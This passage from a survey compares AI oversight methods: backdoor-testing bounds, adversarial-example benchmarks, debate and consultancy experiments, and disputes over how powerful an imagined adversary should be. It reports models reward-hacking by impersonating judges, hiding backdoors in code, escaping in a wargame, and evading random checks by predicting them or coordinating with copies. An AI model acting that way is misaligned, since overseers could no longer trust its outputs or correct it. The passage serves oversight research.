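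The third result assumes the evaluator is limited to polynomial-time computation. Each input is a pair (x, y), and it is a trigger if f(y) = x, where f is a function that nobody can efficiently reverse without a secret key. People who have the key can make every input in real use a trigger, but an evaluator without it has almost no chance of finding one. This holds only if the evaluator cannot compute f, since otherwise they could pick any y and use (f(y), y) as a trigger.

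Srivastava also gives a number of samples that would be enough for evaluators who can inspect the model's internals. The proof is flawed because its correction for measurement errors yields the harm on trigger inputs multiplied by their frequency, which it then treats as the harm alone. That sample size is therefore unproven, but the bounds for outside testing don't depend on it. Those bounds concern specially constructed models, and Srivastava does not claim that training typically produces them.

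### Which results can be compared

The table shows who is limited in each result. In the last five rows, the judge is the defender or evaluator, and there is no separate honest adviser.

| Result | Dishonest party | Honest party | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Unlimited | Unlimited | Polynomial time |
| Debate with little reading (2026) | Unlimited | Unlimited | Reads about log n bits |
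| Hubinger's scale (2020) | None; models are optimal | Unlimited | Polynomial time |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Unlimited | About T log T steps | Human judgements don't grow with T |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Limited prover or unlimited estimator | Equally limited prover or somewhat larger estimator | Human judgement in the last round |
| Li and colleagues' debate (2026) | Unlimited | Must be able to answer the subclaims | One human judgement per debate |
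| Single prover, robust computation (2026) | Unlimited | Polynomial time | About d/ε queries |
| Same, with cryptography (2026) | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | About 1/ε queries |
| Backdoor game, unlimited defender (2024) | Unlimited, but with a random trigger | – | Unlimited |
| Backdoor game, efficient defender (2024) | Unlimited, but with a random trigger | – | Polynomial time |
| Passive testing (2026) | Triggers more common in use than in tests | – | m random inputs |
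| Adaptive testing (2026) | Triggers equally rare in both | – | m chosen inputs |
| Testing without the key (2026) | Triggers made with a secret key | – | Polynomial time |

Li and colleagues' debate protocol has a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. It covers the same problems, allows the dishonest prover more power, and protects the judge on every question instead of on average. The two guarantees can be compared despite assuming different adversaries, because a protocol that withstands a more powerful prover also withstands a weaker one.

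Doubly-efficient debate faces the same unlimited opponent as Li and colleagues' method, but neither is better in every respect. In the example with 99 papers and three levels, doubly-efficient debate would require the debaters to work through all 970,299 claims but a person to judge only one. Li and colleagues' method would need 191 short debates and 191 human judgements. The better choice depends on how much computation a human judgement is worth. Doubly-efficient debate can also handle unstable arguments.

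The 2018 result covers more problems than doubly-efficient debate, but its honest debater has unlimited computation, so ranking it higher for its coverage would be unfair. The two backdoor rows have the same attacker, so comparing them shows what the defender loses by having to work in polynomial time. The single-prover rows show how much checking the verifier saves if dishonest provers are limited.

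The debate results cannot be ranked against the backdoor or testing results, even with identical limits on the model, because success means something different in each. A debate succeeds if the judge reaches the right verdict, a backdoor defence if it flags the trigger, and a test if it accurately estimates the harm.

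## What do experiments show when rival methods face the same opponent?

An attack's success is easy to define for an image classifier, a program that labels pictures. The attacker alters a picture slightly to make the classifier mislabel it, and researchers count how often this works. To compare defences, they give every attacker the same perturbation budget, which limits how much the picture may change.

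A digital colour picture stores three numbers between 0 and 255 for each pixel. Under a common budget, written 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, a change people hardly notice. Adaptive attacks must use this budget differently against each defence, but the shared limit gives every attacker the same power. A defence's score is its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

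### Why published defences kept failing

Many early defences looked strong because their designers had not tried hard enough to break them. Researchers got past several of them with adaptive attacks.

The paper that reported these attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), recommends scoring each picture by whichever attack works best on it. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on pictures 1 to 4 out of ten, and another on pictures 4 to 8. The second attack alone fools it on five pictures, which leaves a robust accuracy of 50%. An attacker who can use either one fools it on eight, so the robust accuracy is 20%.

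Designers then began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but often did so poorly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had all attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

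A defence's published score therefore depended partly on its designers' skill at attacking it and partly on the attack's settings, which papers rarely reported. *RoBIC* (2021) repeats a cliché of the field, that no two papers report the same statistics for the same attack on the same model and images.

*RobustBench* (2020) is a public leaderboard that tests every defence with the same standard collection of attacks, called AutoAttack, so designers can't raise their score by testing less thoroughly. But AutoAttack may miss a weakness that an attack tailored to the defence would find, so a defence can rank too high.

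### Does the budget describe a real attacker?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that research motivated by security should give at least one convincing example of an attacker who fits the rules it studies. The standard budget fits few real attackers. For instance, someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it or add a border, and has no reason to keep every pixel value within 8 of the original.

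The measure of distance also matters. In a 32 by 32 pixel picture, changing all 3,072 numbers by 8 is almost exactly as large in straight-line distance as turning one black pixel white. If each number's full range counts as 1, the distances are √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 and √3 ≈ 1.73. But the 8/255 budget allows the first change and forbids the second. Robustness to one kind of change need not carry over to another, so a ranking under this budget might not hold for an attacker who alters a few pixels a lot.

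RobustBench was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). Its leaderboard lists only robust classifiers, so *VanillaBench* adds ordinary ones for comparison. The newest robust models come closer to ordinary accuracy on unaltered pictures than early ones did, but the gap is still substantial, especially on harder sets of pictures. Some theorists have argued that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable, and others that better training can achieve both. ARC's requirement of competitiveness raises a similar question, since a defence can lead the leaderboard while making the classifier noticeably less accurate on unaltered pictures.

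### Advisers who are told which answer to defend

In experiments on scalable oversight, the opponent is a strong model that may argue for a wrong answer, and researchers measure how often a weaker judge answers correctly. They compare debate with consultancy, where one model advises the judge and answers the judge's questions, and with direct answering, where the judge gets no help.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared all three on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the consultant and both debaters, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. Each comparison kept the questions, the judge and the arguing model the same.

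Kenton and colleagues tested assigned consultancy by running it twice on every question, telling the consultant to defend the right answer once and the wrong answer once. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore score exactly 50%. Judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues admit that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and nobody contradicts it.

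Debate did less well against direct answering. In three of the tasks, only the arguing models could read the article containing the answer. Debate helped every judge except the weakest on these tasks, but letting the judge read the article helped more. In five other text tasks, the judge had the same information as the debaters. On those, debate significantly helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, while the weakest and strongest judges did better without debate.

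In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it believes. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. A judge who always believed it would therefore score 84% on the other text questions, up from 50%, although neither model had changed. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it believes and the other argues against it. On the questions with a hidden article, open consultancy scored higher than open debate, reversing the earlier ranking.

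Judges in both open formats were more accurate when the model had chosen correctly, but the difference was much larger in consultancy. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time under consultancy when the adviser is right and 15% when it is wrong, and that the figures for debate are 85% and 50%. If the adviser is right on a share s of questions, the judge's accuracy is

0.15 + 0.80s for consultancy, and 0.50 + 0.35s for debate.

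Consultancy beats debate if the adviser is right more than about 78% of the time. At 84%, consultancy is slightly ahead, but if the adviser always lies, the judge is right 15% of the time under consultancy and 50% under debate. Worst-case analysis is about the adviser that always lies, so high average accuracy with a mostly truthful model is weak evidence for consultancy.

The open results also cover a different set of questions, because Kenton and colleagues took them from the assigned conversations instead of running new ones. They selected the conversations in which the model happened to be defending the answer it would have given anyway. Judges did worse with a consultant that chose the wrong answer than with one assigned it, probably because the questions that fool a strong model are harder. Developers had also trained all the arguing models to be honest, which may have made them poor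 at lying.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. It also cites earlier experiments with human consultants and judges, in which many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

### A common score

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to ranking methods by the judge's accuracy. They imagine a method in which the judge always believes the model's answer. In a quick test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this method would look excellent even though it involves no oversight.

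Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

ASD = log p_true − log p_false.

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the same model has argued for that one. Because the model argues for both answers, the score doesn't depend on how often today's models are truthful. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the score is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the score is 0.

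The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The arguing models were two versions of Claude 3.5, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The results below use a squared-error version of the score, which runs from −2 to 2.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
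| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate ranked first, but only by a small margin. It raised the average probability that the judge gave to the true answer, p, from about 81% to about 85%, on only 100 problems. The score is 4p − 2 when the judge's two probabilities must add up to 1, which is the case both when the debaters speak at once and when the judge works alone.

The poor result for consultancy is more surprising, since consultancy differs from the one-argument method mainly in letting the judge ask questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that conversation makes a judge easier to manipulate. But they also told consultants that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, while models in the other two methods had to look for a plausible reading of the question that would make their answer right. Consultants thus had more explicit permission to mislead,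 which may account for some of the gap.

The scores are also averages, so a method that averages 1.4 over 100 questions could still score −2 on one of them, and a capable adversary would look for that question. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the worst scores in future work.

### Four games at one rating gap

A different approach is to fix how much stronger the opponent is. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with Elo ratings, which chess players use. If a guard has rating G and its opponent, whom they call Houdini, has rating H, the guard's chance of winning is

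1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues took 14 models' general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They then had the models play each other at four games, rated each model separately as guard and as Houdini, and fitted lines showing how these ratings rise with general ability.

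| Game | The guard's task | Set-up | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | Five villagers, one killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose between two debaters' answers | 20 questions from each of four datasets | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | 225 programming problems | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 50 games per pair of models | 9.4% |

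The guard has a different job in each game, so these figures aren't a ranking of oversight methods. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, still compare them directly when they say that debate had the highest success rate "among the protocols tested". But a judge who picks a debater at random is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. Debate's 51.7% is thus barely better than guessing, and 10.0% in Backdoor Code may represent more skill. Nobody can use debate to win at Mafia, so the table doesn't help a developer choose between methods for a given task.

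The percentages are also calculated from the fitted lines. The general ratings of the 14 models range from 1103 to 1377, so no two are 400 points apart.

The calculations do include one comparison within a game, between overseeing a strong model directly and working up to it in steps. In the stepwise method, a trusted guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the guard for the next. Suppose that playing strength rises point for point with general ability, and that a guard is evenly matched with a target 400 points above it in general ability. Direct oversight then succeeds half the time. A model halfway between them is 200 points weaker than the target as a Houdini and 200 points stronger than the first guard as a guard, so each of the two steps succeeds with probability 0.76, and both succeed with probability 0.58. With three steps, the probability that all succeed falls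 to 0.56. The game and the target are the same each time, so these figures rank the three plans, provided that the steps are independent and that a model which has passed one step can be trusted as the guard in the next.

Engels and colleagues also found that a model can be a stronger opponent without being better at avoiding detection. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because they more often wrote a program that worked as intended. Among working programs, guards were no worse at spotting a capable model's backdoor than a weaker model's.

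### When a critic helps

Elasky and his co-authors tested consultancy more fairly by letting every model argue for its own assessment. A proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. In debate, a critic also reads the solution and endorses or disputes it. The judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. Both methods generated solutions the same way and, within each pairing, used the same proposer and judge.

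The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
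| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |

The second and third differences are not statistically significant. In those pairings the critic was no better than the unaided judge at recognising correct solutions, so it could give the judge little help. The judges also checked the solutions themselves less often. With gpt-oss, the judge worked through the solution in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed under consultancy, but in only 16–31% of those with a critic.

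The critic's first statement accounted for almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Debate uses more computation than consultancy, but adding a second consultant on the programming problems did not close the gap. This has not yet been tested on the logic puzzles. A simpler prompt improved the first Qwen judge's results under consultancy, and debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

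*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) kept the arguing model the same and changed the judge. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about 100 claims on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. In five experiments totaling 507 human judgments, people gave an answer, read or joined the discussion, and answered again.

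Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Accuracy under assigned consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve, but it finished nine points higher.

The same debater had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy. All of these changes are statistically significant except Sonnet's drop after debate.

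Carro and colleagues then instructed Claude Sonnet 4 judges to start with either a true or a false belief about the subject. Overall accuracy hardly changed under either method, but each method had opposite effects on the two groups. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% among judges with a true belief and raised it from 11% to 21% among those with a false one. Debate slightly strengthened whichever belief the judge already had. In this experiment, debate was better at preserving true beliefs and consultancy at correcting false ones, so a developer's choice would depend on which matters more.

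### Advisers who try to agree

Debate requires each model to stick to its answer. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, instead asked two models to find their exact point of disagreement and let either one change its answer. They tested this on 620 expert-level questions that one model had answered correctly and the other had not. The model pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and the judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B. In double consultancy, both models argued for their answers without seeing each other's arguments.

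| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the better model's first answer | 64.6% |

Every method used the same questions, judges and models, and each exchange could last up to five turns. But the judge working alone had a harder task, because it did not know which two answers were in dispute. Anyone who knew the two answers could score 50% by tossing a coin, so debate added nothing beyond narrowing the choice. Disagreement resolution did better, but slightly worse than always trusting the better model, which would require knowing which model was better.

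The average also combines opposite results for weaker and stronger judges. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better on average with disagreement resolution than with debate, but stronger judges did about three points better with debate.

The two models nearly always agreed in the end, and GPT-4o mini accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the result depends on which model persuades the other. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that both methods would be similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but their experiment does not test this. In debate, an honest model keeps objecting until the end. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest model could persuade the honest one to abandon the right answer, and the judge would then see no objection. The ranking of the methods could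 therefore reverse when one model is dishonest.

### Training against the same judge

All these experiments tested finished models, which did not learn from the judge's verdicts. Training is a tougher test because it rewards a model for whatever convinces the judge, much as an adaptive attack searches for whatever defeats a particular defence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition-style mathematics problems. They did not train the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the ordinary method, the judge read a solution and rewarded the model if the solution seemed correct. In debate, a second copy criticised the solution first and earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

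Under the ordinary method, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. With debate, the judge stayed accurate much longer.

The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% for the ordinary method and 74.7% for debate. A model rewarded using the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary method and that model. More importantly, accuracy under debate stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers working on problems without known answers would not know when to stop training, so they could easily miss the ordinary method's peak.

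The starting model and the judge were the same, but some training settings differed. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate to keep it stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Slower learning can delay the discovery of tricks, which may explain part of the difference in timing, though it less obviously explains the higher peak.

They also had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long criticism. They tried to improve the ordinary method too, by showing the judge two solutions at once or asking for numbered steps, but both changes made the results worse.

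Debate's advantage also depended on the judge. Letting the solver reply to the critic improved results when the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited it to fewer than fifty words, but not when they used the normal judge. Comparing a two-turn debate before one judge with a three-turn debate before the other would therefore mix the effect of the reply with the effect of the judge's strength.

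Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers, both with and without a critic. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak in each case. The normal judge was still more reliable under debate than under the ordinary method. They call this a fairly mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one simply told to deceive.

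A program can check answers in mathematics, but judges may find it much harder to separate sound arguments from persuasive ones on questions of value or open-ended work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it premature to rank debate against recursive reward modelling or process reward models for AI agents in commercial use. Process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning, do well in mathematics because people can check each step, but agents' work often has no such steps to label.

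## Should the shared adversary be unlimited, limited, or dropped?

Experimenters can test oversight methods only against models that exist. For future models, researchers have to decide how much power to give an imagined adversary. Some alignment researchers set no limit, some set one near the level of expert humans, and others think imagining an adversary is the wrong way to study training.

### The case for no limit

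Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) that a design's safety should not depend on its makers correctly guessing the adversary's power. His example is a computer that checks passwords. A careful programmer worries that an intruder will read the password file, so they encrypt it and hide the key. But the computer can still decrypt the file, and an intruder may be able to make it do so. Hiding more keys helps little, because someone who has found the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk. A better programmer stores only a hash of each password, which is hard to turn back into the password, so the system no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

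Yudkowsky calls this habit of removing assumptions "security mindset". He contrasts it with "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them one at a time. Like Carlini and colleagues, he notes that someone looking for a fault may find one that random inputs would almost never trigger. He adds that the danger comes from the search, whether or not the searcher is hostile.

Yudkowsky had already applied this thinking to AI in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016). In the test, developers imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome. If it would then do something terrible, they have written a program that would hurt them if it could. He compares such a program to a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. NASA would fix the fault even if no such alignment was due for a century.

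Suppose programmers watch an AI for unexpected gains in power, ready to press a pause button. They are safe only if they can react faster than the AI gains power. Yudkowsky would instead design the AI to detect any new ability and stop until someone approves using that ability. That design should work even if the gain takes a millisecond.

The omnipotence test gives the AI unlimited power but assumes its goals are whatever the design produces. An unlimited adversary class would also include models that want to do harm, and no safeguard can stop a hostile model that can bring about any outcome. A design can therefore pass the omnipotence test and still fail against an unlimited adversary. Random checks and review by a copy, the two safeguards used as examples earlier, fail even the omnipotence test if the model wants to do harm, because they work only while it lacks certain powers. A developer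 therefore can't use the test to choose between them.

Yudkowsky allows limits for a second line of defence, where he considers it reasonable to estimate an AI's actual powers and build precautions around the estimate. For example, developers might put the hardware in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the AI tries to contact the outside world without permission. These precautions assume that the AI has realistic powers and must obey the laws of physics, so developers who accept his test would still have to compare such precautions against a limited adversary.

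ARC refuses to limit the adversary for a practical reason. Christiano and colleagues want training methods that work however far developers scale up their models and whatever the models learn, because a weaker method might fail before anyone could replace it. They add that researchers might get no clear warning until the danger was close.

### What if every method fails?

An adversary that defeats every method gives researchers no way to rank them. Defenders of unlimited analysis can reply that finding a case where every method fails would itself be a discovery. Christiano and colleagues hope to find either a method that works on paper or a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and undermines their belief that the problem is solvable. In *My research methodology*, Christiano calls a general explanation of why alignment might be impossible a second "victory condition". He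 thinks theorists can usually either solve a problem or understand why it is hard, and that such an explanation could identify the assumptions any working method would need.

The paging problem gives some support to this view. The proof that no deterministic algorithm can have a competitive ratio below the size of the cache doesn't help designers choose between LRU and FIFO. But it shows that they can beat that ratio only by using random choices or by assuming something about the requests.

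An equally useful result in alignment would have to be specific. The general objection that a clever enough model will get around anything does not identify an assumption that would help. A story that defeats every known method is also weaker than a proof that no method can work, since someone may invent a method that the story does not defeat.

### One demanding test for many plans

In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI tested a range of other researchers' plans against the "sharp left turn" he expects, in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its alignment does not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but people later invented birth control, and they now pass on many of their abilities through culture and textbooks instead of genes. An AI might similarly gain many of its abilities in ways that gradient descent does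 not control.

The table gives three of the plans, with replies from other researchers.

| Plan | Soares's objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to be truthful | Nobody knows how to keep it truthful through the turn | Truthfulness alone was never meant as a plan for the central problems |
| Elicit latent knowledge | The reporter may stop understanding the model after the turn | ELK is not meant to solve this problem |
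| Divide work among narrow AI services | Either the services are too weak to matter, or one of them contains the whole problem | This misrepresents the proposal |

Soares explains his objection to ELK by imagining scientists who scan mammals' brains throughout mammalian evolution. The scientists learn to decode vision very well. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scientists can no longer use their tools to tell what it is thinking. On truthfulness, he argues that nobody could yet build a very capable AI that reliably pursues even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. Truth is a harder target because it depends on what the AI communicates and what its operators believe.

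Soares held all these plans to the same assumption, as a fair comparison requires. But most of them failed, so the test does little to show which is best. He also wrote both sides of each conversation and warned that he might be misrepresenting people. One reader said he should have quoted what they had published.

Most of the researchers who replied did not think a sharp left turn was likely. Rohin Shah agreed that the plans he was considering hardly dealt with one, and explained that he did not expect it to happen. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Christiano said he would find the idea more convincing if Soares had examined many plausible approaches, shown how each failed, and then used the sharp left turn to explain what the failures had in common. Soares's verdict is therefore mainly useful to people who share his forecast. For someone who gives a sharp left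 turn a 20% chance, a plan that would fail if one happened might still be the best available.

### The case for a stated limit

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The plan covers AI systems up to the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It deals mainly with misuse by people and misalignment in the models. It also outlines how developers could combine its safeguards into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

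Shah and colleagues do not expect progress to stop at this level, but they expect it to be roughly continuous, with no large jumps in general ability as developers steadily add computing power and research effort. If they are right, developers can test safeguards on each generation of models and correct problems before the next generation makes them much worse, rather than having to solve every problem of far more capable AI in advance.

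The limit becomes dangerous if models pass it before anyone has replaced the safeguards. Suppose that capability rises by at most g points a month on some scale, that developers test their models every t months, and that replacing a safeguard takes r months. After a test, developers can wait until the next one only if the safeguard will hold for models at least

g × (t + r)

points above the current one. With g = 2, t = 3 and r = 6, this margin is 18 points. If AI speeds up research and g rises to 10, it is 90 points. Continuous progress can therefore still be too fast, as Shah and colleagues recognise when they warn that AI-driven research could leave developers little time to react. If a single jump could exceed any margin the safeguards have, more frequent testing would not solve the problem.

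A limit on general ability also doesn't limit individual skills. Claude's attack on HAWK shows how far a model can get in one specialised field. Another model might be average at most tasks but very good at predicting which of its outputs people will check. It would fall within the limit and still defeat random checks.

Developers who set a limit therefore need a rule for what happens when a model reaches it. They could borrow one from MIRI's dialogue, which proposes measuring how much an AI improves and suspending it if the improvement exceeds a set amount. This would combine a limited adversary with a precaution that does not depend on people reacting in time, but it would still require a measurement that the model could not manipulate.

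Some methods have a limit built in. Abram Demski, who wrote the builder-breaker essay discussed earlier, gives the example of a quantilizer. This kind of AI picks at random from the best fraction q of the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take, rather than taking the best action it can find. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for that person. So if one in a million of the person's actions would be disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 1% acts disastrously with probability at most one in 10,000. With q at one in a million, that bound rises to 1 and guarantees nothing. Demski values the theory because it defines how much optimisation is too much.

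### The case for dropping the adversary

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, argues that computer security is a poor model for machine learning because attackers look for a system's flaws and the laws that govern training do not. He thinks security mindset would also be a terrible way to raise children with good values. Pope agrees that security thinking would be appropriate once a misaligned model existed, but he objects to treating the training process as an enemy. Shlegeris drew the same distinction between a model and the process that trains it.

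A critic replied that parents do childproof their homes. He also pointed out that training is a search through possible programs for one that scores well. The search has no intentions, but it may still find a program that exploits a mistake in the scoring. Yudkowsky gives a similar reason for caring more about searches than about enemies.

Pope uses ice cream to explain how to avoid this. Evolution gave people brain circuits that reward eating sugar and fat. Eating ice cream activates them, so people come to want more of it. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AI for bad actions. The critic asked whether this just meant using the true reward function. Pope admits that this isn't easy, since developers often train a model to assign the rewards and don't know exactly what it will reward. The breaker's story about faked camera footage relies on the same weakness, because the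 raters reward a video that they would reject if they knew how the AI had made it.

Pope also expects today's alignment methods to keep working as AI improves. He lists eleven attempts to find better ways to train or build AI, including networks that edit their own parameters and programs that search for new training algorithms. Most did not work very well. He argues that when an advance does succeed, developers can usually combine it with existing alignment methods.

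*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises a book by Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. Barnett and his colleagues have a stake in the argument, since critics say their work will destroy the world. But their title raises a fair point against unlimited adversaries. Carlini and colleagues objected to defences that no attack could refute, and a prediction of failure is just as hard to refute if its supporters can answer every successful test by imagining a stronger model.

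Alex Turner, who later helped write Google DeepMind's plan, was the commenter who complained that builder-breaker makes people give up on simple reward training too soon. More generally, he argues that the game encourages researchers to "condition on speculative dangers". After several rounds, they may be working on very strange methods to avoid a danger that an experiment could have ruled out at the start.

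Demski replied that if a counterexample depends on something testable, the builder can test it as the next move. Turner accepted this. He said he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, and that his main point was that experiments can settle some of the uncertainty.

Demski also pointed out that people can play the game with probabilities. In ARC's version, a consistent counterexample counts however unlikely it is. In a probabilistic version, the builder claims only that a method will probably work. The breaker still looks for counterexamples, and a builder who considers one improbable has to state the assumptions that make it so. Both can then ask whether these assumptions are probable enough to rely on.

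This can separate methods that tie in the worst case. Suppose there is a 10% chance that future models will be able to predict random checks and a 30% chance that they will be able to coordinate with copies of themselves. Random checks then have a 10% chance of failing, and review by a copy has a 30% chance. If the two abilities are independent, the chance that both safeguards fail is 3%. But if every model that can predict the checks can also coordinate, that chance is 10%, and adding review by a copy to random checks doesn't reduce the risk. The hidden keys in MIRI's dialogue have the same weakness.

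In general, the worst-case value of a method gives way to an average,

E(p) = sum over a in A of π(a) × u(p, a),

where π(a) is the probability of facing adversary a. Researchers still have to use the same adversaries for every method, and now they must use the same probabilities too. The average can also favour a method that usually does very well over one that avoids a rare catastrophe, unless u counts the catastrophe heavily enough.

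### What evidence could settle the disagreement?

Much of the dispute is about whether AI will gain abilities in jumps. In a comment on Soares's essay, a reader asked what would change Soares's mind and suggested smooth scaling laws for in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a new task from the text it is given without any change to its parameters. Shah's case for a stated limit would be stronger if this ability rose predictably over many generations of models. Soares's forecast would look much more plausible if a small increase in computing power suddenly gave a model skills in many unrelated fields. One clear jump would be stronger evidence for his forecast than several smooth generations would be against it, because a jump might still come later.

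Pope and Soares also disagree about where future abilities will come from. Pope expects most of them to come from training on large amounts of data, during which developers can also influence the model's values. Soares expects important gains from what an AI works out for itself. One could test this by giving AI agents long projects and measuring how much of their improvement comes from their own notes and discoveries. The results would support Pope if the agents remained aligned as they learned more, but Soares's concern would be harder to dismiss if their abilities grew and their alignment did not, even without a sudden jump in ability.

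Turner and Demski disagree about which models training favours. Turner expects an AI rewarded for approaching a diamond to start by using simple concepts it already has, such as "diamond". These concepts would shape its later learning before it understood its training in any detail. Demski thinks a large enough network may already contain the beginnings of a model of the training process. Rewards based only on outputs might not distinguish that model from a concept of diamonds.

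Turner suggested an experiment in which researchers would take an agent trained to imitate demonstrations, use interpretability tools to find the concepts behind its decisions, and see which ones further training with rewards strengthens. Demski said he would consider the problem of deceptive models basically solved by a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process, if developers could use it without giving up other things they want. Turner objected that Demski's argument would count against any loss function, even a perfect one. Demski already expected to need training based on the network's internals as well as its outputs.

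Even a clear result might not persuade Demski, because he doubts that experiments on current models reveal much about far more capable ones. He compares this to trying to learn what is over the next hill by looking only at this side. Researchers could address his doubt by using one generation of models to predict, in writing, how an alignment method will perform on the next. If such predictions kept succeeding across large gains in capability, a stated limit on the adversary or a set of probabilities would be more credible. If methods that had worked well kept failing without warning, researchers would have more reason to demand methods that work against an unlimited adversary.

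In 2021 Christiano recommended doing theoretical and empirical work at the same time, because he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. Even a method that looked safe on paper would need experiments. For example, a theorist might show that it costs only a bounded amount more than ordinary training, but developers would still need to measure whether it costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times as much.

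## How could researchers write down and measure a shared capability bound?

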